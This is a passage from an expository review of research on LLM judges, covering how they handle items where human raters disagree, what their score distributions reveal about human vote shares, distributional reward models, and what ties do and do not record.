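where s is the standard deviation of the human averages across items and e is the standard deviation of the judge's error. With s = 0.75 and e = 1, the correlation is 0.60. A subset of similar responses has less variation in its human averages. If s halves while the error stays the same, the correlation drops to 0.35. Disagreement has a similar effect, because ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5 always average 3, and an even split between two responses gives an average preference near zero. Jiang and colleagues got consistent results with other ways of choosing the subsets, but any set of near-equal responses will have this narrower range. Comparing the size of the judge's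 errors in each subset would avoid the problem.

Another weakness of their disagreement measure for pairs is that it ranks a pair everyone considers equal as slightly more disputed than one that divides people almost exactly in half. The measure adds half the ties to the votes for the more popular response, divides by the number of raters and subtracts the result from 1. With 25 raters, a 13–12 split scores 0.48 and a unanimous tie scores 0.50. The subsets of "most disagreed" pairs can therefore mix these two cases, which the winner-rate experiment kept apart. The separate ratings don't have this problem because the researchers used entropy, which measures how widely the labels are spread and is zero when everyone gives the same one.

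The results show that a judge's score is a poorer guide to the average rating on these items. They don't show how often the judge named a winner, so they complement the winner-rate experiment but don't replicate it. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes other parts of the study. It examines two results on how similar models' outputs are, and the conclusion that changes made when a model is used, such as different prompts, are not enough to make its outputs more varied. One of its criticisms is that the original comparisons lacked an adequate baseline.

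### Neutral when answering, decisive when judging

Many language models try to stay neutral when a user asks them a disputed question directly. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, tested whether models also stay neutral as judges. They drew about 900 questions with two defensible answers from ten datasets, covering moral dilemmas, politics, cultural norms, unsolved scientific problems and matters of taste. Where a dataset showed how people's answers were split, they generally kept questions on which no more than 70% of people gave the same answer.

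One question was "Is it better to have a large social circle than a few close friends?" In the first condition, the model answered the question itself and could say that it was debatable. In the judging conditions, another copy of the model wrote a response of up to 100 words for each side. The judge then either compared the two responses, with a tie allowed, or scored each from 0 to 10. The judging prompts came from Zheng and colleagues. The researchers ran each judge three times and reversed the order of the two sides in half the cases. They counted a tie or two equal scores as neutral.

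In every category, all five models were less neutral as pairwise judges than when they answered directly. The share of neutral outcomes fell by 72 to 96 percentage points on matters of taste, depending on the model, and by 79 to 96 points on controversial questions. Separate scoring reduced neutrality less on these questions and increased it on some others. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku was 62 points more neutral when it scored ambiguous inferences about short stories. After reading the judges' explanations, Radharapu and colleagues concluded that judges often give equal scores when both sides are well argued.

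A model that calls a question debatable and then picks a winner may not be contradicting itself. A person can think a debate has no right answer and still think one speaker argued better. The judging prompt lists qualities such as relevance, accuracy and depth, so the model may be choosing the better piece of writing. A side experiment in the study supports this. When the researchers replaced the written arguments with single words such as "yes" and "no", GPT-4o gave both sides very low scores and became extremely neutral, apparently because there was little to assess.

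Other evidence suggests that the judges do favour certain positions. They often sided with saving more lives in moral dilemmas, answered "no" to scientific questions with mixed evidence, such as whether cranberry juice prevents urinary infections, and preferred watching sport on television because it is convenient. But the same model wrote both arguments, and it may have written better ones for the side it favoured. A researcher could test this by pairing a strong argument for each side with a weak one for the other and checking whether the verdict depends on the position or the quality of the writing. It would also help to have people compare the same arguments, because the human data in this study record how people answered the questions, and they might divide differently over the arguments.

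In a further experiment, two models debated each question and a third chose the winner or called a tie. The researchers varied both the debaters and the judge. As judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku called a tie in 8% to 11% of cases, GPT-4o in 33% to 40%, and Llama 3.1 8B in 62% to 65%, whichever models debated. The number of ties therefore depended mainly on the judge. If two judges score different sets of questions, a higher tie rate from one doesn't show that its questions are more contested.

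### What newer judges weigh differently

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 judges, including recent models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, on 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public sources. Each judge chose an overall winner and also compared the responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and level of detail. The researchers asked about each attribute separately, with the responses shown in both orders, which took 182.7 million calls to the models.

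Judges often agreed about the attributes even when they chose different winners. In one case, 19 judges split 11 to 8 over two responses about home workouts, A and B. All 19 found response B more specific, and all 18 that gave consistent answers on insight found response A more insightful. Across the collection, two judges agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons when they chose different winners and 91.9% when they chose the same one. These figures exclude two judges with severe position bias and count an attribute only when each judge gave the same definite answer in both presentation orders.

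To estimate how much each attribute mattered to a judge, Cao and colleagues fitted a logistic regression:

P(A wins) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)

Each d records which response has more of an attribute, each w is the weight the judge gives that attribute, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability. Suppose two judges agree that the long necklace answer, A, is more detailed (d₁ = 1) and that B is more concise (d₂ = −1). With b = 0, if the first judge gives detail a weight of 1.0 and concision a weight of 0.6, the total is 0.4 and that judge chooses A about 60% of the time. If the second judge has those weights reversed, it chooses A only about 40% of the time, so the two judges tend to pick different winners even though they describe the responses in the same way.

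The fitted weights were similar when the researchers estimated them from different halves of a judge's verdicts, but they varied between judges. Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. These weights summarise the verdicts and don't reveal the computation inside the model.

Judges' agreement on attributes is high on average, but it is lower when they choose different winners. In those cases, two judges agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time and on the correctness of the final answer 66.0% of the time, compared with 50% for coin-flipping. Judges therefore sometimes disagree about which response is right, and an evaluator shouldn't treat those disagreements as differences of taste.

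Seven people rated 23 of the cases, including 21 chosen because the judges had disagreed. On those 21, pairs of raters agreed on the better response 57.6% of the time and on its attributes 92.8% of the time. This resembles the pattern among the judges, but 21 selected cases can't show how common that pattern is among people.

An evaluator can also change the weights. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons and fitted new weights to the reference labels in each source. Average agreement with the labels on new pairs rose from 66.48% to 71.97%. Part of this gain came from one source with unusually predictable labels, and the gain across the other 16 was 3.99 points. Preferences differed between sources, and longer responses tended to win in one dataset and lose in another. Fitting a judge to either dataset makes the standard explicit, but the adjusted judge still picks one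 winner per pair and doesn't record how many people would have chosen the other response.

Only this study covers recent judges, and it doesn't measure how often they call a tie when people are split. Zhang and colleagues published the final version of their paper in July 2025, but the models they name date from 2024 or earlier. The five models in the neutrality study are just as old, and the judges that Jiang and colleagues tested include GPT-4o. The number of ties varied so much between judges of the same period that 73.8% is a poor estimate for a judge in use today. Repeating the winner-rate test would take little work, because the individual MultiPref ratings are public and the gap between split pairs and ties was clear with fewer than 200 pairs in each group.

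### Majority, tie or shares

Whether a judge is wrong to name a winner on a split item depends on what the verdict is for. Zhang and colleagues argue that an ideal judge would call a tie where preferences are likely to diverge. They are concerned about how judges score systems that follow a consistent policy, such as asking for clarification whenever a request is ambiguous or refusing if any user would think it unsafe to comply. Suppose people split evenly on 100 ambiguous prompts between a clarifying question and an answer that covers several readings, and the judge always prefers the answer. The system that asks questions scores zero. If the judge instead calls every item a tie, and each tie counts as half a win, that system scores 50 out of 100, which matches the share of people who prefer its responses.

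Ties therefore suit a comparison of general ability, where the evaluator doesn't want a disputed point of style to decide the ranking. They work less well as the split grows more uneven. If 80% of people prefer the fuller answer, a tie still gives the clarifying system 50 points, although it pleases only 20% of users. Zhang and colleagues also suggest removing split items from such tests or analysing them separately, which avoids assigning a score but requires a way to identify those items.

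The case for following the majority is strongest when a decision allows only one answer. A company that must choose a single default style for its chatbot will please more people with the majority's choice, and a tie doesn't help it choose. But it still has to decide whose majority counts. Radharapu and colleagues, who mostly favour neutrality on the questions in their benchmark, give the example of alcohol laws, which differ between countries. Developers in each country may want their model to take the local position, even though a worldwide vote would be split.

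The judge's third option is to report its estimate of the vote share, such as 55% for A. One way to compare the options is to treat each verdict as a prediction of whether a randomly chosen person will prefer A. "A wins" puts the probability at 100%, a tie puts it at 50%, and a reported share puts it at that share. If p is the true share of people who prefer A and q is the predicted probability, the average squared error is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

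| People who prefer A | "A wins" | Tie | Exact share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.248 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.188 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.048 |

By this measure, a tie describes people better than a winner does until the majority reaches 75%. A tie is almost as accurate as the exact share on a 55–45 item, but much worse than naming the winner on a 95–5 item. If the evaluator instead counts how many people get the response they prefer, choosing the majority's response is best whatever the size of the majority. Much of the disagreement over the right verdict is therefore about whether a judge should describe opinion or make a choice.

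Shares are the most useful output for research on disagreement, for training systems to serve different groups, and for safety decisions where a minority of 5% should be handled differently from one of 45%. An evaluator who has them can still pick the majority's response, or call a tie when the majority falls below a chosen threshold. But the estimates have to be accurate. If a judge reports 90% for A when the true share is 55%, its squared error is 0.37, which is worse than calling a tie, and readers may trust the precise figure more than a bare verdict.

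Some split items shouldn't be decided by a vote. If two of four raters prefer the Sieve of Eratosthenes response because they miss its mistake, a judge that detects the mistake should still mark that response down.

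## What the judge's probabilities hold, and whether they track human opinion

Before a language model writes each token (a word, part of a word or a number), it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The judgement distribution is the set of these probabilities for the possible verdicts or scores. A judge that answers "A" may have given "B" nearly as high a probability. If these probabilities matched the human vote share, an evaluator could use them to show how divided people are without collecting more ratings.

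### Reading the distribution

Suppose a pointwise judge must answer with a whole number from 1 to 9. At the position where the number should appear, the model gives each token a raw score called a logit. An evaluator can take the logits of the nine valid answers and convert them into probabilities:

P(k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_9)]

Here z_k is the logit for the answer k. Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, apply this formula to judges whose weights are public. Commercial models may reveal less. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, asked GPT-4o for scores from 1 to 99 without an explanation, and OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. On average, the scores among those tokens accounted for 88% to 90% of the probability, and the researchers couldn't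 see how the rest was distributed.

Many evaluators ignore the probabilities and take the most likely score, which is the mode of the distribution. The table shows hypothetical distributions for the two necklace answers.

| Score | Long answer, A | Short answer, B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The most likely score (the mode) is 8 for A and 7 for B, so A wins. The mean weights each score by its probability. For A it is 8 × 0.40 + 6 × 0.35 + 5 × 0.25 = 6.55, and for B it is 7 × 0.45 + 8 × 0.40 + 6 × 0.15 = 7.25, so B wins. The mode ignores the 60% probability that A gets a 5 or a 6. If the evaluator drew one score for each answer at random according to these probabilities, B would win 55% of the time, A would win 24%, and they would tie 21%.

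An evaluator who can't see the probabilities can estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. With ten draws, the share of 8s for answer A has a margin of error of about ±30 percentage points. The counts also depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. At a temperature of 1, the draws follow the original probabilities. At 0.7, the setting in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, the three probabilities for A would become 0.43, 0.35 and 0.22, and at zero the judge would always answer 8.

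### How steady a single judge is

The steadiest of that study's 12 judges matched their own most common score 70% to 80% of the time, while the least steady, including Llama 3 8B, did so only 40% to 50% of the time. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, by contrast, a Llama model of the same generation and size gave a response the same score in all three runs 97.3% of the time. The two studies used different prompts, scales and responses, so the consistency figures describe the whole set-up and not just the model.

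A judge that scores consistently can still be wrong. The Llama model's scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average human ratings and were on average 23 points too high on a 0 to 100 scale. Qwen2.5 7B gave exactly the same score 92.3% of the time, but its correlation with the human ratings was 0.340. The human raters hardly disagreed, so a split in opinion doesn't explain these errors.

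The steadiness of a judge's scores is also a poor guide to whether people agree. If half of people would give a response 8 and the other half would give it 4, a judge that always answers 8 is consistent, but its scores don't show the split. Another judge might waver between 5 and 6 on a response that everyone rates 5.

### Why the mean beats the mode

Wang and colleagues tested four judges (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Prometheus 2 7B) in three formats. The judges scored each response separately, scored both in one prompt, or chose between them. In each format, they gave verdicts with and without first writing a short explanation. The test items came from the four parts of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and from MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' question set. These combinations gave 120 comparisons, and the mean was more accurate than the mode in 92.

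These comparisons share models and items, so they are not 120 independent tests. But the gains were large when judges scored responses separately without explanations. On RewardBench, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

Most of this gain comes from pairs where the mode gives a tie and the mean gives a winner. With the mode, GPT-4o gave the two responses equal scores on 17% of RewardBench pairs, and each tie earned half a point. On those pairs, using the mean picked the right response 72% of the time. That adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 percentage points, which is nearly the whole improvement. For Llama, the same calculation accounts for 6.7 of the 7.1 points gained.

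This is an improvement when every item has a right answer, as in RewardBench. The MT-Bench accuracy figures also leave out the items most likely to be split. Wang and colleagues used only the 1,132 items, out of 1,814, where all human judgments named the same winner. Since only 961 items had more than one human judgment, at least 171 of the "unanimous" ones had only one. The 92 wins show that the mean is better at finding a winner people agree on, but not how it behaves when they disagree.

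A second measure does include the disputed items. For each of the 1,814 pairs, the researchers averaged the human judgments, counting a win for A as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a win for B as 0. They compared this average with a continuous prediction based on the judge's two score distributions:

prediction = E(X_A − X_B) / [E|X_A − X_B| + SD(X_A − X_B)]

X_A and X_B are the scores, E is the average and SD is the standard deviation. The result runs from −1 to 1, and a wider spread of scores moves it closer to zero. For the necklace answers it is −0.70 / (1.30 + 1.43) = −0.26, or 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. If 55% of people prefer A, the squared error is (0.37 − 0.55)² = 0.03, even though the prediction favours B. Using the mode gives "A wins", a prediction of 1, and the squared error is (1 − 0.55)² = 0.20.

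On the real data, switching from the mode to this prediction reduced GPT-4o's average squared error from 0.145 to 0.097. Some of that reduction could come simply from making less extreme predictions, which usually have smaller errors on disputed items whether or not the judge can identify those items.

Probabilities also help when swapping the order of the answers changes the verdict. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 90% probability in one order and 45% in the other. The usual rule is to record a tie, but if the evaluator averages the probabilities first, A gets 67.5% and wins. In one set of tests with Llama 3.1 8B, combining the distributions before choosing a verdict raised accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%.

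### How written reasoning narrows the distribution

Many judging prompts ask for an explanation before the verdict. Wang and colleagues found that this narrowed the judgement distribution in every comparison they reported for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench responses one at a time, explaining first reduced the average standard deviation from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1, or from about 0.8 points to 0.3 on the original scale from 1 to 9. When GPT-4o chose between two responses, the standard deviation fell from 0.065 to 0.002, so the distribution showed almost no uncertainty.

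The distribution narrows because the model computes the final probabilities after writing its explanation. Once it has written that the long necklace answer is more thorough and useful, a verdict for the short one would contradict its own text. Wang and colleagues attribute the narrowing to this commitment to one line of reasoning.

Their measurement includes only one explanation per judgment, so it can miss variation between explanations. Suppose half of a judge's explanations focus on detail and always lead to a score of 8, while the other half focus on padding and always lead to a 5. The distribution after either explanation has no spread, but repeated runs would produce both 8s and 5s. An evaluator who wants both an explanation and a distribution should therefore sample several explanations and average their probabilities. Wang and colleagues did not test this averaging, so the fall from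 0.103 to 0.039 may overstate how much of the total spread disappears.

The explanations often made the judges less accurate too. In the two scoring formats, using the mean, judges did better without an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. But smaller models often needed an explanation when choosing between two responses. On MT-Bench, Prometheus 2 7B was 75.4% accurate with an explanation and 33.4% without. The researchers tried only one reasoning prompt per format, so a different prompt might have less effect.

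### What "60% A" can mean

Suppose the distribution gives A a probability of 60%. The judge may be 60% confident that everyone prefers A, or certain that 60% of people do. In both cases, a randomly chosen person has a 60% chance of preferring A. The difference appears when we choose two people, as the table shows for three possible beliefs.

| What the judge believes | One random person prefers A | Two random people agree |
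|---|---|---|
| 60% chance that everyone prefers A, 40% chance that everyone prefers B | 60% | 100% |
| Even chance that A's vote share is 90% or 30% | 60% | 70% |
| A's vote share is certainly 60% | 60% | 52% |

The last figure is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. In general, if m is the average of the vote shares the judge considers possible and v is their variance, the probability that two people agree is

1 − 2m(1 − m) + 2v

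The judgement distribution gives at best m and doesn't contain v, which measures how unsure the judge is about the share itself. An evaluator needs both to predict how much people will disagree.

A common way to check a judge's probabilities can miss whether people are divided on each item. An evaluator might collect 100 items on which the judge gives A a 60% probability, ask one person about each, and find that 60 of them prefer A. The judge is then well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often the predicted outcome occurs. But we would expect the same result whether people unanimously preferred A on 60 items and B on the other 40, or split 60–40 on every item. If the evaluator asked two people about each item, the pair should agree on all 100 items in the first case and about 52 in the second.

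The standard instructions don't ask about readers' preferences, so the 60% may instead reflect the judge's doubt about a fact. For example, a judge that can't tell whether the Sieve of Eratosthenes solves the user's problem might put 60% on the response that uses it.

Some of the spread comes from the format. If a judge always chooses whichever response comes first, averaging its probabilities over both orders gives exactly 50–50, which looks like an even split but is position bias. Models also favour certain numbers. When GPT-4o scored MT-Bench responses from 1 to 99 after an explanation, multiples of five had an average probability of 0.036 each, while the numbers adjacent to them had 0.002 each. A distribution with peaks at 75 and 80 may therefore reflect a bias toward round numbers.

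### Comparing the distribution with human ratings

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues correlated the standard deviation of the human judgments with that of the judge's distribution, using the 961 MT-Bench items that had more than one human judgment. For GPT-4o, the correlations ranged from 0.19 to 0.27, depending on the format and whether the judge explained its verdict. For Llama 3.1 8B, they ranged from 0.14 to 0.24 in the scoring formats and were close to zero when it chose between the responses.

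These correlations are weak, but the human data limit how strong they could be. Each item had only about 2.6 human judgments on average. With so few votes, an evenly split item will often look unanimous, so even a judge whose probabilities matched the true vote shares would have a correlation well below 1 with the observed votes.

The researchers also used 1,000 responses from HelpSteer2, with GPT-4o rating five attributes of each response in one run. The correlation between GPT-4o's spread and the spread of human ratings was 0.24 for helpfulness, 0.36 for correctness and 0.32 for coherence. There was no correlation for complexity and verbosity, which GPT-4o rated last. Its distributions were about as wide for the later attributes as for the earlier ones, so the result can't be explained by the judge becoming more certain during the run, as the researchers had suspected it did.

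Wang and colleagues measured how far, on average, probability would have to move along the scale to turn the judge's distribution into the human one. On HelpSteer2's five-point helpfulness scale, this distance was 0.87 points when they used only GPT-4o's most likely score and 0.75 points when they used its full distribution. For Llama, the distance fell from 1.04 to 0.88. Using the full distribution helped little on preferences between two MT-Bench responses.

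The improvement on HelpSteer2 could have occurred even if the judges didn't recognise the disputed responses, because human ratings vary and almost any reasonable spread around the judge's score will match them better than a single number does. One test would be to give each response the judge's distribution for another response with the same average score. If the match stayed equally good, the judge's spread would contain no information about that particular response.

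The judge's score distributions nearly always had a single peak, whereas ratings from people split into two camps, with half giving a response 8 and half giving it 4, would have two. Wang and colleagues calculated how much probability they would have to add to a distribution to remove any second peak. For GPT-4o on the 1–9 scale, this was about 1% of the total without an explanation and practically nothing with one. This fits uncertainty about the exact score better than a prediction of two opposed groups.

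The researchers also tried HelpSteer2's pairwise preferences. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B both showed severe position bias, and the variance of their predictions did not correlate with human disagreement. So the evidence that a judge's probabilities track human opinion is weakest for choosing between two responses, the task that matters most for split items.

### Asking the judge for the vote share

An evaluator can also ask the model directly what proportion of people would give a certain answer. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* Their five datasets, each with several human labels per item, covered hate speech (one dataset), emotions in online posts (three) and preferences between chatbot responses (HelpSteer2).

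In one condition, the model predicted the percentage of raters who would choose a given label. In the other, it output the most likely human label, and the researchers counted its answers over ten runs. They measured the gap between the predicted and human shares. They also tested whether the model predicted more disagreement on items where people disagreed more, using the correlation between the human and predicted values of p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who choose the label.

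Across 120 comparisons on random samples of items, stated percentages were closer to the human shares than repeated sampling was 92.5% of the time, and tracked the amount of disagreement better 95% of the time. Much of this advantage probably comes from the fact that sampling asks the model for the majority label. A model that is certain people split 60–40 should give the same label in all ten runs, which the evaluator will count as 100%. Repeated answers therefore measure the model's confidence about the majority, while a stated percentage estimates the vote share. Sampling predicted the majority label more accurately in most comparisons.

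Ni and colleagues then tested models trained to reason on problems with a single checkable answer, such as math problems. They compared DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models derived from it with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. On 200 items per task where people were closely divided, the reasoning models were further from the actual split in human opinion in 82% of comparisons. The researchers warn that such models may overlook disagreement if they replace human raters.

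The harm is narrower than that warning might suggest. In the closely divided set, the minority made up between a third and a half of the raters, so a model that always answered "50%" would be off by at most 17 percentage points. A high score on this set therefore shows that a model avoids extreme answers, but not that it can identify disputed items. On random samples, the reasoning models were slightly closer to the human shares, doing better in 62% of comparisons. They tracked the amount of disagreement better in only 40%, but that difference was not statistically significant. These results suggest that reasoning training makes models overconfident on close items, but its effect on their ability to identify those items is uncertain.

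Asking the ordinary chat models to reason before they answered had the opposite effect, bringing them closer to the human shares in 72% of comparisons on random samples and 70% on the closely divided items. Written reasoning can help if the prompt asks about disagreement. Ni and colleagues told the models to consider how culture, context and ambiguous wording might lead people to disagree, whereas Wang and colleagues' judges wrote arguments for a score or a winner, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict.

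Adding five labelled examples to the prompt made the models' estimates of vote shares on chatbot preferences in HelpSteer2 worse in every comparison, although such examples usually helped with hate speech. A prompt developed for another task therefore may not work on split preferences.

### Reward models that predict a spread

Another option is to train a model on the individual votes. A standard reward model gives each response one number, r, and predicts preferences with the Bradley-Terry formula:

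P(A preferred to B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))]

If the two numbers are nearly equal, the model predicts a result close to 50–50. It can't show whether people will find the responses equally good or disagree strongly about them. Zhang and colleagues addressed this by giving each response a normal distribution of rewards with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The difference between the two rewards then has

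mean = μ_A − μ_B

variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

The correlation ρ accounts for people judging similar responses alike. During training, the researchers based ρ on the share of raters who called the pair a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. The table shows the predicted votes, rounded to whole percentages, for two pairs, each with a mean difference of 0.2.

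| Label | Standard deviation 0.3 | Standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 0% | 26% |
| A slightly better | 16% | 18% |
| Tie | 83% | 20% |
| B slightly better | 1% | 17% |
| B significantly better | 0% | 20% |

A standard model with the same difference of 0.2 would give A a 55% probability for both pairs. The new model distinguishes a pair that most people call a tie from one on which people disagree.

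Training compares the predicted percentages with the actual votes, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

loss = Σ h_k × log(h_k / q_k)

Here h_k is the share of raters who chose label k, and q_k is the predicted share. The researchers added 0.05 to every predicted share and rescaled the total to 1, which keeps the loss finite. If half the raters significantly prefer A and half significantly prefer B, the loss is about 2.5 for the narrow prediction in the table and 0.8 for the wide one, so training favours the wide one.

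The fixed thresholds matter because they help determine how wide the spread should be. Zhang and colleagues compared their model with an earlier version that learned only which response each rater preferred and ignored ties and strength of preference. For any pair, doubling both the difference in means and the standard deviations leaves that version's prediction unchanged, so those votes alone can't determine the spread. On MultiPref, the earlier version chose the preferred response only 53.3% of the time, compared with 66.4% for the new model.

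For HelpSteer2's scores from 1 to 5, the researchers also trained a five-class model, with the same kind of loss, to predict the proportion of raters who will give each score. The model chooses the response with the higher expected score. To find divisive responses, it multiplies the predicted probabilities of a 1 and a 5. The product is 0.09 if both are 30%, but 0.006 if they are 1% and 60%.

The researchers tested whether each model could identify strongly diverging pairs. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen diverging pair gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen pair on which people agreed. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. For standard models, they treated a smaller difference in reward as a sign of disagreement.

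| Model | MultiPref: preferred response | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: preferred response | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained on majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Standard, trained on all votes | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Five-class | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

Training the standard model on every vote made almost no difference to its AUROC, because it still assigned each response only one number. The mean-and-variance model was better at finding disagreement and no less accurate at choosing the preferred response.

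However, an AUROC of 0.62 is too low to identify individual split items reliably. Suppose 11 of every 100 pairs diverge strongly, as in MultiPref, and the disagreement scores of the diverging pairs and of the rest follow bell curves of equal width. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the other pairs, the model would flag only about 19% of the diverging ones, which is about two correct flags and nine false ones per 100 pairs. The AUROC also has a margin of roughly ±0.08 if the test included the 74 strongly diverging MultiPref pairs counted earlier. The improvement over 0.46 is probably real, but its size is less certain.

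Such a model may still be useful for choosing which items people should check. Zhang and colleagues applied the five-class model to responses from five leading systems on WildBench and read the 50 prompts with the highest average disagreement scores. Of these, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and WildBench's judge always preferred the complying response. Eight were ambiguous. In six of those, one system had asked for clarification, and its response lost five times. The researchers didn't report how often the same problems occur in randomly chosen prompts, so we can't tell how much the model improved the search.

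### Training a judge on individual ratings

Lyu and colleagues asked whether an existing judge could learn to match human ratings without retraining the whole model. Their method changes the model's internal state at one layer while it processes an item:

new state = h + αVa

h is the original state, a long list of numbers. V contains a few directions in which the method can move this state, a sets the distance along each direction for the current item, and α controls the overall strength. The method learns V and a from individual human ratings, while the judge's weights stay fixed. Once trained, the method needs no human ratings for new items.

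For ordered scales, the training loss is the ranked probability score. For every cut-off on the scale, such as "3 or lower", it compares the predicted probability of a score in that range with 1 if the rater's score is in the range, or 0 if it isn't, and then adds up the squared differences. Averaged over raters, the loss is lowest when the predicted distribution matches theirs. If a rater chose 5, predicting 4 also gives a lower loss than predicting 1, whereas a count of correct scores would treat both as equally wrong.

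The researchers used 14 sets of ratings, including helpfulness ratings from HelpSteer2 and coding preferences from its successor, HelpSteer3. They measured the gap between human and predicted ratings with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which here runs from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.83 for distributions with no overlap. With Qwen2.5 7B as the judge, the average distance fell from 0.565 for the original probabilities to 0.352 after training.

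A simpler method achieves most of that improvement without using the judge's internal state. The best method that only converts the judge's output probabilities into new ones reached 0.377, or 88% of the total gain. Such a conversion can correct a judge that is generally too certain or too generous without learning much about individual items. A useful comparison would be to predict each dataset's average human distribution for every item in it, since any improvement over that must come from differences between items.

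A distance of 0.352 is still large, about the same as the distance between a 60–40 vote and a judge that puts 97.5% on the majority's choice. Some of it comes from the small number of raters. If the true split is 60–40 and three people vote, a prediction of exactly 60–40 will still have an average distance of about 0.20 from the observed votes. Progress also varied between tasks. The distance fell from 0.542 to 0.432 on HelpSteer2 and from 0.641 to 0.546 on the HelpSteer3 coding preferences, which had the largest distance of the 14 sets after training.

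Learning from individual ratings also improved predictions of the average. The correlation between the judge's scores and the average human scores rose from 0.449 to 0.579, so an evaluator who only wants an average can benefit from keeping the separate ratings. Lyu and colleagues found that retraining a judge's weights to match the human distributions worked even better, but it involved training about 88 times as many parameters.

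Both approaches require access to the model's internals, and the judges in the study were open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. An evaluator using a commercial judge can convert its output probabilities if the provider supplies them, but fitting that conversion still requires a sample of items with several human ratings each.

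## What a tie records and what it leaves out

Several situations produce ties, and most of them aren't splits. An evaluator who has only a judge's verdicts therefore can't assume that the tied items are the split ones, even though a tie is the only verdict without a winner. Suppose ten people compare the two necklace answers and are allowed to say they have no preference.

| Situation | Prefer A | No preference | Prefer B | Points for A | Pairs of raters who agree |
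|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone finds the answers equal | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 out of 10 | 45 of 45 |
| Half strongly prefer each answer | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 out of 10 | 20 of 45 |

Ten people compare answers A and B, and A earns one point for a win and half a point for a tie. A scores 5 out of 10 whether all ten people call it a tie or five prefer each answer. In the first case, a developer could use either answer and nobody would mind. In the second, either choice would disappoint half the users.

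A third kind of tie occurs when the judge picks whichever answer comes first, so its choice changes when the order is swapped. This can happen even when all ten people prefer A. Some ties don't involve a judgment. *LaoBench* (2025), a benchmark for the Lao language, repeats the request if the judge's output is invalid and records a tie if the second output is also invalid.

An even split can also be recorded as a win. In the ChaosNLI dataset, 100 people labelled each item, choosing between two or three labels depending on the task. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found 28 items out of 3,000 where the leading labels tied, such as 49 votes each with two for the third. The dataset still gives each of these items a single label, which depends on the order in which the code counted the votes.

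### Four ways to produce a tie

The most direct way to get a tie from an LLM judge is to offer one as an option in the prompt. The tie is then the judge's verdict that the responses are equal, but some judges rarely give one. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 compared pairs of responses that visitors to Chatbot Arena had already voted on. It called a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn queries, and in 1,102 cases it picked the opposite winner from the voter.

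Equal pointwise scores also count as a tie, but the judge may give equal scores only because its scale is coarse. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a GPT-5 judge that could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, so 67% of pairs had equal scores. On a set of 7,000 pairs, 59.8% had equal scores, but the same judge called a tie on only 3.9% when it compared the responses directly, so most of the ties came from the scale. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) similarly found, with three judges, that the scoring format determines the pattern of ties almost regardless of the judge.

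Equal scores can hide a split even when accurate. If half of people would give the long necklace answer 8 and the short one 4, and the other half the reverse, both answers average 6. A judge that predicted these averages perfectly would return a tie.

Conflicting verdicts after an order swap show that the order affected the judge. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested this on pairs of search results where one result had a higher relevance grade, so every pair had a right answer. Depending on the model, about 24% to 45% of pairs became ties because the judge picked a different result after the swap. On the remaining pairs, every judge picked the better result more than 85% of the time.

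Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, examined where such ties come from. They collected four verdicts per item, two for each order of the responses, and counted a 2–2 result as a tie. Of the Qwen judge's 929 ties at temperature zero, 905 occurred because it always chose the response it saw first.

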